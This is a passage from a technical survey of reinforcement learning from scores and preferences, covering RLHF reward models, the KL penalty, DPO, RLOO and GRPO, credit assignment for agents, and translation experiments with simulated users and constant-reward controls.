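Sokolov and colleagues assumed that two outputs take the user twice as much effort as one. On that assumption, the 115,000 comparisons in the last row of the table correspond to 230,000 outputs, against 370,000 for the 2015 algorithm. The pairwise algorithm therefore saves 38% of the effort in that row, while using 69% fewer iterations. For handwriting and noun phrases, it would require more reading than the 2015 algorithm.

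### The reward model

In RLHF, developers usually fit the reward model r(x,y) to people's comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y<sub>1</sub> preferred to y<sub>2</sub>) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,y<sub>1</sub>) − r(x,y<sub>2</sub>))))

If two outputs have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. If one output's reward is higher by 1, the probability that the person prefers it is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's actual choice. The loss is therefore 0.31 when the preferred output's reward is higher by 1, and 1.31 when it is lower by 1.

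The choice probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every output for a given input doesn't change them. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their model's rewards to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's outputs. Because their labellers chose among four outputs, they used the four-way version of the formula, in which the probability of choosing an output with reward r is exp(r) divided by the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all four.

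The 2016 pairwise algorithm also uses the exponential of a difference, but its formula determines which pair of outputs the system shows, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula predicts which output the person will choose. In the 2016 algorithm, the person's answer updates the policy directly.

### The penalty and the best possible policy

Write π for the policy and ρ for the starting model. RLHF maximises

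E[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π, ρ)

where KL(π, ρ) is the average of log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over the policy's own outputs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In effect, each sampled output earns the reward R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)). An output that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 2.3β. Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

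REINFORCE still works if we replace the reward with R. R depends on the policy, which adds a term to the gradient, but that term averages to zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

This objective has an exact solution for each input. Define

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

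E[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π, ρ) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by exp(reward/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1.

In the purse example, the starting probabilities are 20%, 30% and 50% and the rewards are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, the best policy gives the three candidates 51%, 28% and 21%. With β = 0.1, it gives the first candidate 99%. With no penalty, as in the 2015 objective, it gives the candidate with the highest reward 100%, whatever the starting probabilities.

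Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep outputs within the range where the reward model is valid and to encourage variety. In their style tasks, they also used it to keep the text coherent, since they asked labellers to judge only the style.

The formula describes the optimal policy, but training may not reach it. In a test with a known reward from a sentiment classifier, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum and compared it with a policy they trained with PPO. After two million samples, the trained policy still fell well short, though longer training closed most of the gap.

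The formula also led to a method that needs no separate reward model. Solving it for r gives β log(π*(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) plus a constant for each input, and the constant cancels when we compare two outputs for the same input. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the preferences.

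RLHF makes two changes to the 2015 objective. The first is a learned reward that developers can query without limit. Kreutzer and colleagues had also made this change for translation. In a typical run, Ziegler and colleagues scored two million outputs using a reward model fitted to between 5,000 and 60,000 human choices. In the 2015 loop, a user would have had to judge all two million. Getting a second score for the same input now takes only computing time, so the old objection to two-point feedback no longer applies.

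The second difference is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This penalty changes the optimum, whereas a baseline only changes how smoothly training reaches it. How far the penalty limits over-optimisation is an empirical question.

### One action or many

The 2015 objective treats a whole translation as one action. In 2016 the Heidelberg researchers described their algorithms as decision processes with a single state, in which the system receives the input, acts once and gets a score. PPO, as RLHF developers usually apply it, treats each token (a word or part of a word) as an action. The state is the input plus the tokens written so far.

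Both descriptions lead to the same objective. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so rewarding the sentence is equivalent to giving every token the same reward. The disagreement is about whether it helps to give different tokens different amounts of credit.

The reason to judge words separately is that a low score for the "twist" sentence should not count against its good words. An actor-critic method trains a second model, the critic, to predict the final reward from an unfinished output. Suppose the critic predicts 0.4 before the first word, 0.2 after "It" and 0.05 after "It attacks". The method can then attribute each drop to the word that caused it. Nguyen and colleagues used such a critic for translation, although their feedback was a single score per sentence.

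The critic's predictions reduce variance but bias the update when they are wrong. PPO usually manages this trade-off with a setting called λ. At λ = 0, a token's credit depends only on the immediate change in the prediction. At λ = 1, the credit is the final reward minus the critic's prediction before that token, so the critic is only a baseline and adds no bias.

The case against starts from the fact that text generation is much simpler than the problems researchers designed reinforcement learning for. A robot that knocks over a glass cannot go back and try another movement, and it may not be able to predict what a movement will do. A translation program can predict the result of choosing a word exactly, because the new state is the old text plus that word. It can also return to any point and try something else. With enough computing power, it could build the whole tree of possible translations.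 Researchers in semantic parsing used this freedom to run many candidate queries for the same question.

With bandit feedback, the program can still generate alternative outputs, but the user won't score them all. A reward model can score them all. Giving every token equal credit is simple, but that does not show it is right. A program that can return to any point in a sentence can also estimate the value of the unfinished sentence by completing it several times, without training a critic.

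### The experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested whether assigning credit to individual tokens is worthwhile. They attribute the bandit formulation to the 2017 papers by Kreutzer and by Nguyen, and write that nobody had explored it for aligning large language models. They trained two models of about seven billion parameters, Pythia and Llama, on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogues that Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants.

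Their preferred method was REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019. It samples k outputs for each prompt and uses the average reward of the other k − 1 as the baseline for each one. With two outputs, the update is

½ (R<sub>1</sub> − R<sub>2</sub>) (∇ log π(y<sub>1</sub>|x) − ∇ log π(y<sub>2</sub>|x))

which is two-point feedback, with the reward model in place of the user.

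The table gives the percentage of test outputs that GPT-4 chose over a reference answer. "Vanilla policy gradient" is PPO with λ = 1 and without its limits on update size.

| Method | Credit | Reddit summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four outputs | Whole output | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two outputs | Whole output | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, average-reward baseline | Whole output | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
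| Vanilla policy gradient | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | No reward model | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Ahmadian and colleagues also tested the parts of PPO separately. Lowering λ from 1, which reduces variance but adds bias, steadily reduced the reward. PPO's clipping, which limits large updates, affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it helped slightly. They attribute this to the strong starting model, which gives most of the probability to a few sensible tokens at each step. Earlier researchers had found that REINFORCE worked poorly with large vocabularies, but they had started from weak or random models.

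The fairest comparison between the two views is REINFORCE against vanilla policy gradient, where REINFORCE, the whole-output method, leads by only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. This is good evidence that token-level credit was unnecessary in these tasks, but it only weakly suggests that token-level credit did harm.

The 32-point gap between PPO and RLOO on the Llama dialogues deserves less weight. PPO's answers there averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, so the PPO run may have gone wrong. The win rates also come from GPT-4's judgments rather than people's, and Ahmadian and colleagues did not study over-optimisation.

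### Estimators in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers at DeepSeek had independently dropped the critic in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It keeps PPO's clipping. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GRPO is rapidly becoming the standard for training agents, which are language models that use tools such as a browser to carry out tasks over many steps.

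Unlike RLOO's average, GRPO's includes the output's own reward, but this hardly matters. In a group of G outputs, a reward's distance from the full average is always (G − 1)/G times its distance from the average of the others. For a group of four, the factor is three quarters, which a slightly larger learning rate would offset. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises expecting only a modest difference. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) trained models to find the right place to click on a screen, and in a small comparison RLOO averaged 65.7% and GRPO 65.3%.

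Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, has a larger effect. Rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 produce the same update as rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, so a trivial difference in reward can lead to a large step. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains a research agent with RLOO, points out that RLOO preserves the size of the gap.

Most successors to GRPO are small fixes. Dr. GRPO changes GRPO's normalisation, which can lead to ever longer outputs. DAPO skips groups in which every output earned the same reward, because there is nothing to learn from them. GSPO limits updates by the probability of the whole output rather than of each token, which brings it closer to the bandit view.

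Many developers have also dropped the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model without the penalty and says that recent large open systems have converged on omitting it. These systems often learn from problems whose answers a program can check. A checker may have loopholes, but it does not become less reliable merely because the outputs no longer resemble the starting model's, so there is less need for the penalty. With a checker and no penalty, the objective is again the expected score of sampled outputs, as it was in 2015.

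### Long tasks and the return of step-by-step credit

Whole-output credit works best when outputs are short, the starting model is strong and each step has a known result. Agent runs are often long, and the results of their steps are often uncertain. A web page can change between visits, and a deleted file may be impossible to recover. Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts typical agent runs at 10 to 100 or more turns and often over 100,000 tokens. If an agent makes one bad tool call on the third turn and dozens of good ones afterwards, GRPO penalises all the calls equally if the run fails.

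Of the 56 methods for dividing credit that Zhang counts as central, 31 are for agents or a mixture of tasks, 21 for reasoning in a single output, and 4 for groups of agents. For mathematics, VinePPO returns to points in a solution, completes it several times from each, and judges the steps by the average result. This is possible because text generation can restart from any earlier point, but it requires many extra samples. Other researchers train process reward models, which score each step of a solution.

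For agents, credit is usually assigned by turn. GiGPO compares different actions that agents took in the same situation. *MetaResearcher* (2026) cites a gain of more than 12% for GiGPO over GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text. *VETTA* (2026) combines credit for turns and tokens. In one successful run, the agent had to find a book and look at it under a lamp. Its three turns earned credits of 1.49, 2.35 and 1.88. Within the command to pick up the book, the word "take" gained 0.18 and "from" lost 0.70. It is unclear why "from" deserved less credit in a command that worked, and the example doesn't show whether such fine distinctions are real or noise.

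Some developers still assign credit to whole runs rather than to smaller parts. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training the open-source models of the same name with a "single-step" version of GRPO, which treats each complete multi-turn run as one action.

Group baselines can delay training on long tasks because each update has to wait for the slowest run in the group. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes learning from one run per task instead. This avoids the wait but brings back the 2015 problem of judging a single score with no other attempt to compare it with.

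## Experiments with simulated users

The convergence proof for the 2015 algorithm gives no estimate of how many scores a system needs or how good it will become. Researchers first studied these questions with simulated users, programs that score each output against a reference hidden from the system.

When researchers adapt a trained translation system to a new kind of text, they use its BLEU on the new texts before adaptation as the floor. The ceiling is the BLEU of another system trained on reference translations of those texts. The main result is how much of the gap a system closes by learning from scores alone.

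### Adapting a translation system

In 2015 Sokolov and colleagues took a French–English system trained on 1.6 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament and adapted it to news commentary. Learning could only rerank the 5,000 candidate translations the system had already produced for each sentence. Learning from single scores raised BLEU from 25.8 to 27.1 on a 0-to-100 scale. The dueling bandits algorithm, which compares the best translations of two versions of the system, reached 27.3. The ceiling was 28.5, so single scores closed a little under half of the gap and comparisons a little over half.

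That ceiling is modest. The system that set it had learned to translate from the same parliamentary debates, and the researchers adjusted its 15 weights using only 1,057 news translations. The bandit system went through 43,194 news sentences up to 100 times, receiving as many as 4.3 million scores. About a thousand references therefore produced a better system than several million scores did, at least when the system had so few weights.

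The table gives BLEU for this experiment and its successors. Except in the first row, "comparisons" refers to the pairwise algorithm of 2016.

| Experiment | Start | Single scores | Comparisons | With references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, re-ranking, news | 25.8 | 27.1 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| 2016, re-ranking, news | 25.9 | 26.9 | 27.5 | 28.4 |
| 2016, new search after each update, news | 26.5 | 26.7 | 27.3 | 28.3 |
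| 2017, neural, news | 27.2 | 31.3 | 29.0 | 33.3 |
| 2017, neural, TED talks | 24.4 | 30.2 | 24.6 | 32.8 (trained on talks alone) |

The neural systems of Kreutzer and colleagues improved far more than the older ones, by 4.08 points on news and 5.89 on talks, using about 750,000 scores each. They also had more room to improve, since training on reference translations raised the neural news system by 6.1 points. Training on single scores achieved two thirds of that gain, and the average-reward baseline accounted for 1.2 of the 4.08 points.

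The neural systems trained on scores also forgot less, losing 1.9 points on parliamentary debates, compared with 4.7 after training on news references. This is probably because a system learning from scores is trained on translations it already tends to produce, whereas a reference may contain wording to which it gave a very low probability. The system trained on scores had also learned less about news, so some of the difference may reflect less training.

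Learning from comparisons worked less well with neural networks than in the earlier experiments. It improved news translation by 1.79 points after only 8,000 comparisons, but did not significantly improve the translation of talks. The 2016 method had sampled the second output from a model with its ranking of outputs reversed. In a network that generates text word by word, this produces gibberish, so Kreutzer and colleagues reversed the ranking of words at one randomly chosen position and sampled the rest normally. The two translations then often differed in quality only by one bad word, which may have left little to learn.

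In the 2016 and 2017 experiments, the researchers also decided when to stop training by measuring BLEU on 1,000 or 2,000 reference translations from the new field. A company could do the same, but it could then also train on those references, so the experiments do not quite represent a case in which nobody can supply a correct answer.

### Tagging, parsing and handwriting

The pairwise algorithm's final results make its speed less impressive. In 2016 Sokolov and colleagues also tested three tasks outside translation. The first two rows of this table show errors, so lower is better. The last row shows the F-score, which combines the share of marked phrases that are right with the share of true phrases the system found.

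| Task | Correct answers | Single scores | Comparisons | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, errors | 4.0% | 3.1% | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| Handwriting, wrong letters | 9.9% | 26.1% | 33.2% | 25.7% |
| Marking noun phrases, F-score | 93.5 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 89.1 |

On classification and handwriting, the pairwise algorithm reached its own best performance soonest, but that best was the worst of the three.

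Systems trained on single scores did nearly as well as systems trained on correct answers for noun phrases, and better for classification, although there the system trained on correct answers used a different algorithm. For handwriting, they did far worse. Training also required an unrealistic amount of feedback. For the 5,546 training words in the handwriting data, the single-score algorithm needed 14.4 million iterations, or about 2,600 scores per word.

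*Structured Prediction via Learning to Search under Bandit Feedback*, by Sharaf and Daumé, allowed only one pass through the data and covered three tasks: labelling each word's part of speech, finding the word it depends on grammatically, and marking noun phrases. In one condition, the simulated user gave one score per sentence. In the other, the user also marked each of the system's actions as right or wrong. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and the F-score for the third, averaged over the whole run.

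| Training | Parts of speech | Dependencies | Noun phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.2 | 44.2 | 74.7 |
| One score per sentence | 2.3 | 18.6 | 31.8 |
| With a mark for each action | 89.6 | 57.2 | 90.9 |
| Correct answers | 96.5 | 90.6 | 95.3 |

With one score per sentence, the system became worse at everything. It labelled fewer words correctly than if it had labelled every word a singular noun, which is right about 14% of the time.

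The problem was how the algorithm estimated the number of errors that untried labels would lead to. Suppose it picks one of 45 labels at random for a word, and the finished sentence contains two errors. It then records an estimate of 45 × 2 = 90 errors for that label and 0 for the other 44. These estimates are correct on average over many attempts, but each one is far off. When the algorithm received a score for every action, it could train a second model to predict the errors from untried labels, and the estimates varied much less.

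This result is evidence against one estimator as much as against single scores. Sharaf and Daumé also tried a policy gradient, but they gave it the marks too, so they never tested the Heidelberg kind of update without them. On noun phrases, the 2016 algorithm had reached an F-score of 92.3 without marks or a trained starting model, but it needed 7.5 million iterations, compared with 8,500 sentences here.

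### Imitating human raters

These simulated users always gave exactly the score the researchers wanted to maximise. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if the users' scores differed from it.

They trained German–English and Chinese–English systems on transcripts of TED talks, then let them learn from a single score per translation in one pass over about 165,000 sentences. With undistorted scores, average sentence BLEU rose by 2.82 points for German and 1.08 for Chinese. After five passes, the gains were 6.73 and 4.56 points. But the systems had already seen over 95% of these sentences, with their reference translations, during earlier training. On new talks, one pass raised BLEU, calculated over the whole test set, by 1.82 and 0.86 points.

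Training on the references for the same sentences brought 1.48 and 1.18 points on new talks. These gains understate the advantage of references over scores, because the systems had already learned most of what they could from those references, whereas the scores were new. When Nguyen and colleagues started from systems that had made only one pass through the earlier training data, references brought 3.94 and 2.31 points on new talks, while scores brought only 1.61 and 0.92.

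The researchers then distorted the scores in three ways. The true score s ranges from 0 to 1, and the algorithm receives the distorted score s′.

To imitate star ratings, the simulation rounds the true score s to a coarser score s′ = round(g·s)/g, which leaves g + 1 possible values. A score of 0.38 becomes 0.4 with g = 5 and 0 with g = 1.

High-variance scores simulate disagreement among raters. The researchers took 7,200 translations that several crowd workers had each rated from 0 to 100, and measured how far individual ratings strayed from the average. Raters agreed about very good and very bad translations but not about middling ones. The standard deviation is roughly linear in the average rating s on each half of the scale, at 0.64s − 0.02 below 50 and 67 − 0.67s above it. A translation with a true score of 38 therefore gets a rating between about 14 and 62 two thirds of the time. Each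 simulated rating comes from a normal distribution centered on the true score, with the human variance multiplied by a factor λ.

Skewed scores, computed as s′ = s<sup>ρ</sup>, imitate raters who are too harsh or too encouraging. A score of 0.3 falls to 0.008 when ρ = 4 and rises to 0.74 when ρ = 0.25.

| Distortion | Setting | Effect on the gain in sentence BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Six or more values | None |
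| Coarse | Two values, 0 and 1 | At least one point of gain remains |
| High variance | 20% of the human variance | None |
| High variance | The human variance | About 30% smaller |
| High variance | Up to five times the human variance | Shrinks quickly but stays positive |
| Skewed | Most settings | At least 90% of the gain remains |
| Skewed | Very harsh (ρ = 4) | Up to 35% smaller, for Chinese |
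| Skewed | Encouraging (ρ below 1) | None for Chinese, at most 7% smaller for German |

Variance reduced performance the most, with a 30% loss at the human level of variance. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Nguyen and colleagues' introduction that realistic noise causes no significant loss. The loss is tolerable, though, and paying for more ratings can reduce it. Averaging five independent ratings lowers the variance to 20% of that of a single rating, the level at which the loss disappeared. This would cost five times as much, and collecting single ratings of five different translations might be a better use of the money.

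Skew did little damage because the formula changes every score but never their order, so even the harshest simulated rater prefers the same translations as the fairest. This limits what we can learn from the result, because real raters can get the order wrong, for instance by preferring a fluent mistranslation to a clumsy but accurate sentence. None of the three distortions represents this kind of error. In the high-variance model, errors depend only on the true score, though Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably depend on the sentence too.

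### The 2017 shared task

*A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes a shared task, or public competition, on bandit translation that Amazon and Heidelberg University ran at the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Participants started with German–English systems trained mostly on news and parliamentary text, and had to adapt them to Amazon product descriptions. A web service sent each system a German sentence, accepted one translation, and returned one score before sending the next sentence. It repeated this for 1,297,974 sentences.

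WMT (2017) announced that scores would be based on a combination of several quality models, but the organisers report using sentence BLEU. The references were translations that editors had corrected for Amazon's website. The editors often rewrote them for customers, so a good literal translation could score badly. For *für starke, glänzende nägel* ("for strong, shiny nails"), the reference was "great for strengthen your nails and enhance shine". About half of the sentence pairs came from translations in the opposite direction, so their reference was the original English, even when it was poor. The organisers wanted this noise to make the task more like a commercial one.

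The organisers entered several systems of their own. The University of Maryland and LIMSI, a French laboratory, also took part. The averages below are each system's official total score over the whole run, divided by the number of sentences.

| System | Uses the scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the German sentence | No | 0.050 |
| Winner of the 2016 news task | No | 0.108 |
| Statistical (pre-neural) system, static | No | 0.177 |
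| Best statistical learner | Yes | 0.174 |
| Neural system, static | No | 0.171 |
| Neural learner with a baseline | Yes | 0.164 |
| Neural learner without a baseline | Yes | 0.183 |
| Maryland, domain adaptation | No | 0.191 |

One neural learner beat its static counterpart by 7%. The neural learner with an average-reward baseline, which had done best in Kreutzer and colleagues' experiments, finished below its static counterpart, as did all three statistical learners. The organisers conclude that both statistical and neural learners could outperform their static baselines, but the totals support this only for the neural learners.

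The winning Maryland system was essentially static. Its developers picked the sentences in the general training data that were most similar to the German product descriptions and retrained the system on them. In this competition, knowing what the new texts looked like helped more than having 1.3 million scores.

Total score penalises a learner for every poor translation it tries while exploring, so the organisers inserted the same 4,000 test sentences at twelve points in the run. On these, the learners caught up with the static systems in average sentence BLEU, but the static systems stayed ahead in corpus BLEU, which is calculated over the whole test set. Corpus BLEU sometimes fell while sentence BLEU, which the learners were optimising, was still rising.

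A neural system trained on the hidden references averaged 0.60, but it was translating sentences it had been trained on, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.18 overstates how far the learners fell short.

LIMSI's entry included an early reward model. LIMSI fitted a linear regression to the scores it had received, then used it to predict the scores of candidate translations and choose among them. For each sentence, a bandit algorithm then chose between the adapted system and the original one. This was a year before Kreutzer fitted a reward estimator to human judgments. However, LIMSI's model learned from simulated scores, and LIMSI used it to select translations rather than to train a policy. The entry is missing from the list of completed runs, so we do not know its total.

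### A simulated labeller for a language model

Ziegler and colleagues also began with a simulated labeller. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to predict whether a review was positive, and used its output as the true reward. The language model, a small, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, received an excerpt from a book and generated the next 24 tokens. The simulated labeller always picked whichever of four continuations the classifier scored as most positive.

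With a reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores. Direct training took two million scores, so the reward model reduced the number of questions by a factor of 33 to 100. Early in training, the policy sometimes improved faster with the reward model than with the classifier's scores.

The bandit experiments often needed hundreds of thousands or millions of scores. But the tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, since writing 24 tokens of cheerful text is easier than translating news.

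This labeller was also more consistent than any person, since it never made a mistake or changed its mind. When the researchers compared four outputs themselves, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. The simplest way to imitate such disagreement is to reverse a fixed share of the labeller's choices at random. If the labeller would prefer one of two outputs with probability p, and we reverse a share e of the answers, the recorded probability is

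e + (1 − 2e)p

When a quarter of the answers are reversed, a 100% preference appears as 75% and a 60% preference as 55%. As long as the error rate e is below one half, the better output still wins more often, so a reward model with enough data ranks the two correctly. But it needs more data than it would without errors, and when the two outputs are almost equally preferred, it needs about 1/(1 − 2e)<sup>2</sup> times as many comparisons. That is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, 4 times at 25%, and 25 times at 40%.

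Random reversals also shrink the differences between rewards. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 75% preference corresponds to a reward difference of only 1.1, however obvious the choice was. The KL penalty then becomes relatively stronger and the policy moves less, unless developers rescale the rewards.

The formula depends on errors being spread evenly across pairs. Suppose labellers are right 90% of the time overall but favour the longer summary whenever the shorter one is better. For those pairs, the error rate e is close to 1, so the reward model learns the wrong order, and more labels of the same kind only reinforce it.

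### What a simulated user leaves out

The translation experiments show that an algorithm can learn from one number per output, usually when it starts from a good model and receives a great many scores. A control experiment is needed to tell whether the content of the scores caused the improvement. Nguyen's group could also multiply the simulated raters' variance by five, which is impossible with human raters.

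But the simulated users in these studies made no systematic errors, except for harshness or leniency that did not change how they ranked the translations. Real raters may share a mistake, such as overlooking the wrong banknote, and averaging their ratings does not remove it.

The simulated users also always gave feedback. Real users choose what to rate, and this can change what the system learns. Suppose a mediocre translation scores 0.5 and annoys 20% of its readers enough to rate it, while a good one scores 0.9 but only 5% of its readers rate it. An algorithm that skips unrated translations and uses no baseline in effect gives them a score of zero. The mediocre translation then has an average reward of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 each time the system shows it, and the good one 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so training favours the mediocre one.

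A baseline no longer cancels out either, because the algorithm subtracts it only when someone answers. With a baseline of 0.4, the good translation has the higher value (0.025 against 0.020), but with a baseline of 0.3, it again has the lower one (0.030 against 0.040). Careless answers are another problem, as researchers found when star ratings from eBay's customers failed to improve its translations.

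The designer of a simulation decides what counts as quality, and people may disagree. Ziegler and colleagues checked this for the task of writing positive continuations. They trained one model on the reward from a sentiment classifier and another on 5,000 choices by human labellers, then asked people which continuations were more positive. People chose those of the model trained on human choices 77% of the time.

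## Control experiments on whether the score improves the model

A model can improve during reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to the score. Training exposes it to new inputs and to its own outputs, and can make its answers more uniform. Control experiments with a constant or random score show how much of the gain would have happened anyway. In translation, these experiments became especially important when the gains over good systems turned out to be small.

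### Small gains over strong translation systems

In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) used Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, while most earlier researchers had used weaker networks. They first trained their systems on reference translations, 4.5 million for English–German and about 24 million for English and Chinese, then continued training on the same data with BLEU as the reward.

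| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| References only | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| Then BLEU as reward | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| Then BLEU as reward, mixed with references | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

The reward alone added 0.2 to 0.4 BLEU points, less than the gain from untranslated text. For Chinese–English, Wu and colleagues had their systems translate 4 million Chinese and 7 million English sentences, and added the resulting sentence pairs to the training data. This raised BLEU from 24.29 to 26.13, and reinforcement learning then added 0.6. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) cites the study as evidence that reinforcement learning hardly improves strong recent systems.

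In *RL in NMT* (2020), a post on the blog of her research group, StatNLP Heidelberg, Kreutzer criticised the study. Wu and colleagues computed their rewards from reference translations, which they could have used in more informative ways. They also sampled one translation at a time, as if a user had to judge each one. Kreutzer points out that the large gains in earlier papers came from adapting a system to a new field or from combining rewards with ordinary training. In her view, researchers should study cases where only the reward is available.

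### A reward of 1 for everything

Gains this small could come from something other than the score. Choshen, Fox and colleagues tested this in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019). They trained a German–English system on references until it stopped improving, then continued training with a reward based on BLEU. On news texts, its BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the run with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, it rose to 30.72.

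In theory, a constant reward has no effect on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. But each individual update makes the sampled word more likely, and the system mostly samples words that were already likely, so probability tends to concentrate on them. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect. During training with the BLEU reward, the average entropy of the system's choices, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

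Another reason they doubted the score was that the system stopped learning when they subtracted a baseline that made the average reward zero. Centring rewards this way normally speeds learning up.

It is less clear why more concentrated probabilities would raise BLEU, because a program that always picks the most likely next word produces the same translation if the ranking of the candidates doesn't change. In both runs, however, the correct word ranked first more often than before and second less often, so training also changed the ranking.

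Choshen and colleagues cite none of the bandit papers on translation. Wu and colleagues cite Nguyen's, but nothing from Heidelberg.

### Why rare outputs stay rare

The policy gradient learns only from outputs that the system samples. Suppose the system gives a mediocre translation of the purse sentence a probability of 0.6 and a very good one 0.0001. The table combines all other translations into one to keep the arithmetic short. Each translation has one weight, the step size is 1, and the scores are made up.

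| Translation | Score | Probability | Expected appearances in 1,000 samples | Average change in weight per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She grabs her purse and gives him a twenty" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 600 | +0.048 |
| All others | 0.3 | 0.3999 | 400 | −0.048 |
| "She reaches into her purse and gives him a twenty" | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | +0.00006 |

The average change is the translation's probability times its score minus the average score, where the subtraction is done first and the average score is 0.42. The best translation gains weight, but about 830 times more slowly than the mediocre one, so at first it falls further behind. In nine out of ten runs of 1,000 samples, it never appears. A baseline cannot help, because it only changes how the algorithm treats outputs the system has sampled.

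Now suppose every translation earns a reward of 1. If the system samples the mediocre translation, its probability rises from 60% to 77%. If it samples one of the others, their share rises from 40% to 69%. Either way, the distribution becomes more lopsided, and the very good translation loses some of the little probability it had. Whichever translation gains probability is then more likely to be sampled and gain again.

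Choshen and colleagues simulated reinforcement learning with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and starting probabilities from a real translation system. The correct token received a reward of 2, the other leading tokens received 1, and the rest received 0. Within 100,000 steps, the correct token became the most likely one only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed even after a million steps. The learning rate was 1,000 times the usual one, which should have made learning easier.

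In their real system, the correct token was in first place about two thirds of the time, and in fourth place or lower in about half of the remaining cases. If the simulation is a good guide, training could not have corrected about one case in six. But the simulation treats every choice separately, while a neural network shares its parameters across sentences. A system that receives high scores for "reaches into" in easy sentences may become more likely to use it in the purse sentence too.

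### Adapting to a new field

Choshen's system had little left to learn, because the reinforcement learning used the same data as the earlier training. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) compared this setup with adaptation to a new domain. They used BLEU scores on the same TED talks as the reward for two German–English systems. One had already been trained on reference translations of those talks, and the other on 3.9 million sentence pairs from other sources. The table gives both systems' BLEU scores on new talks.

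| Training | Same field | New field |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Plain policy gradient | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| Rewards rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| Average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Baseline and slightly lower temperature | 34.51 | 24.86 |
| Minimum risk training, five outputs per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |
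| References for the talks | (not applicable) | 29.38 |

In the new field, using BLEU scores as the reward improved the system by up to 4.5 points with one output per sentence and 6.7 with five. The constant reward made the system worse at the usual learning rate and improved it by only 0.09 points at a tenth of that rate. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also tried self-training, in which the system learns from its own translations of the talks without any score. It gained at most 0.1 points, so the new sentences alone do not explain the improvement.

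The concentration of probability does not explain the improvement in BLEU. The constant reward raised the average probability of the most likely token by 115%, more than any informative reward did, but BLEU did not improve. Rescaling the rewards improved BLEU without concentrating the probabilities more than the plain policy gradient did.

Rescaling matters because BLEU is never negative. Like a baseline, rescaling lets the algorithm make poor translations less likely. Kreutzer had called Wu's dismissal of baselines hasty, and in these experiments an average-reward baseline added almost two points. A baseline predicted by a second network, the kind Wu had tested, again brought no gain.

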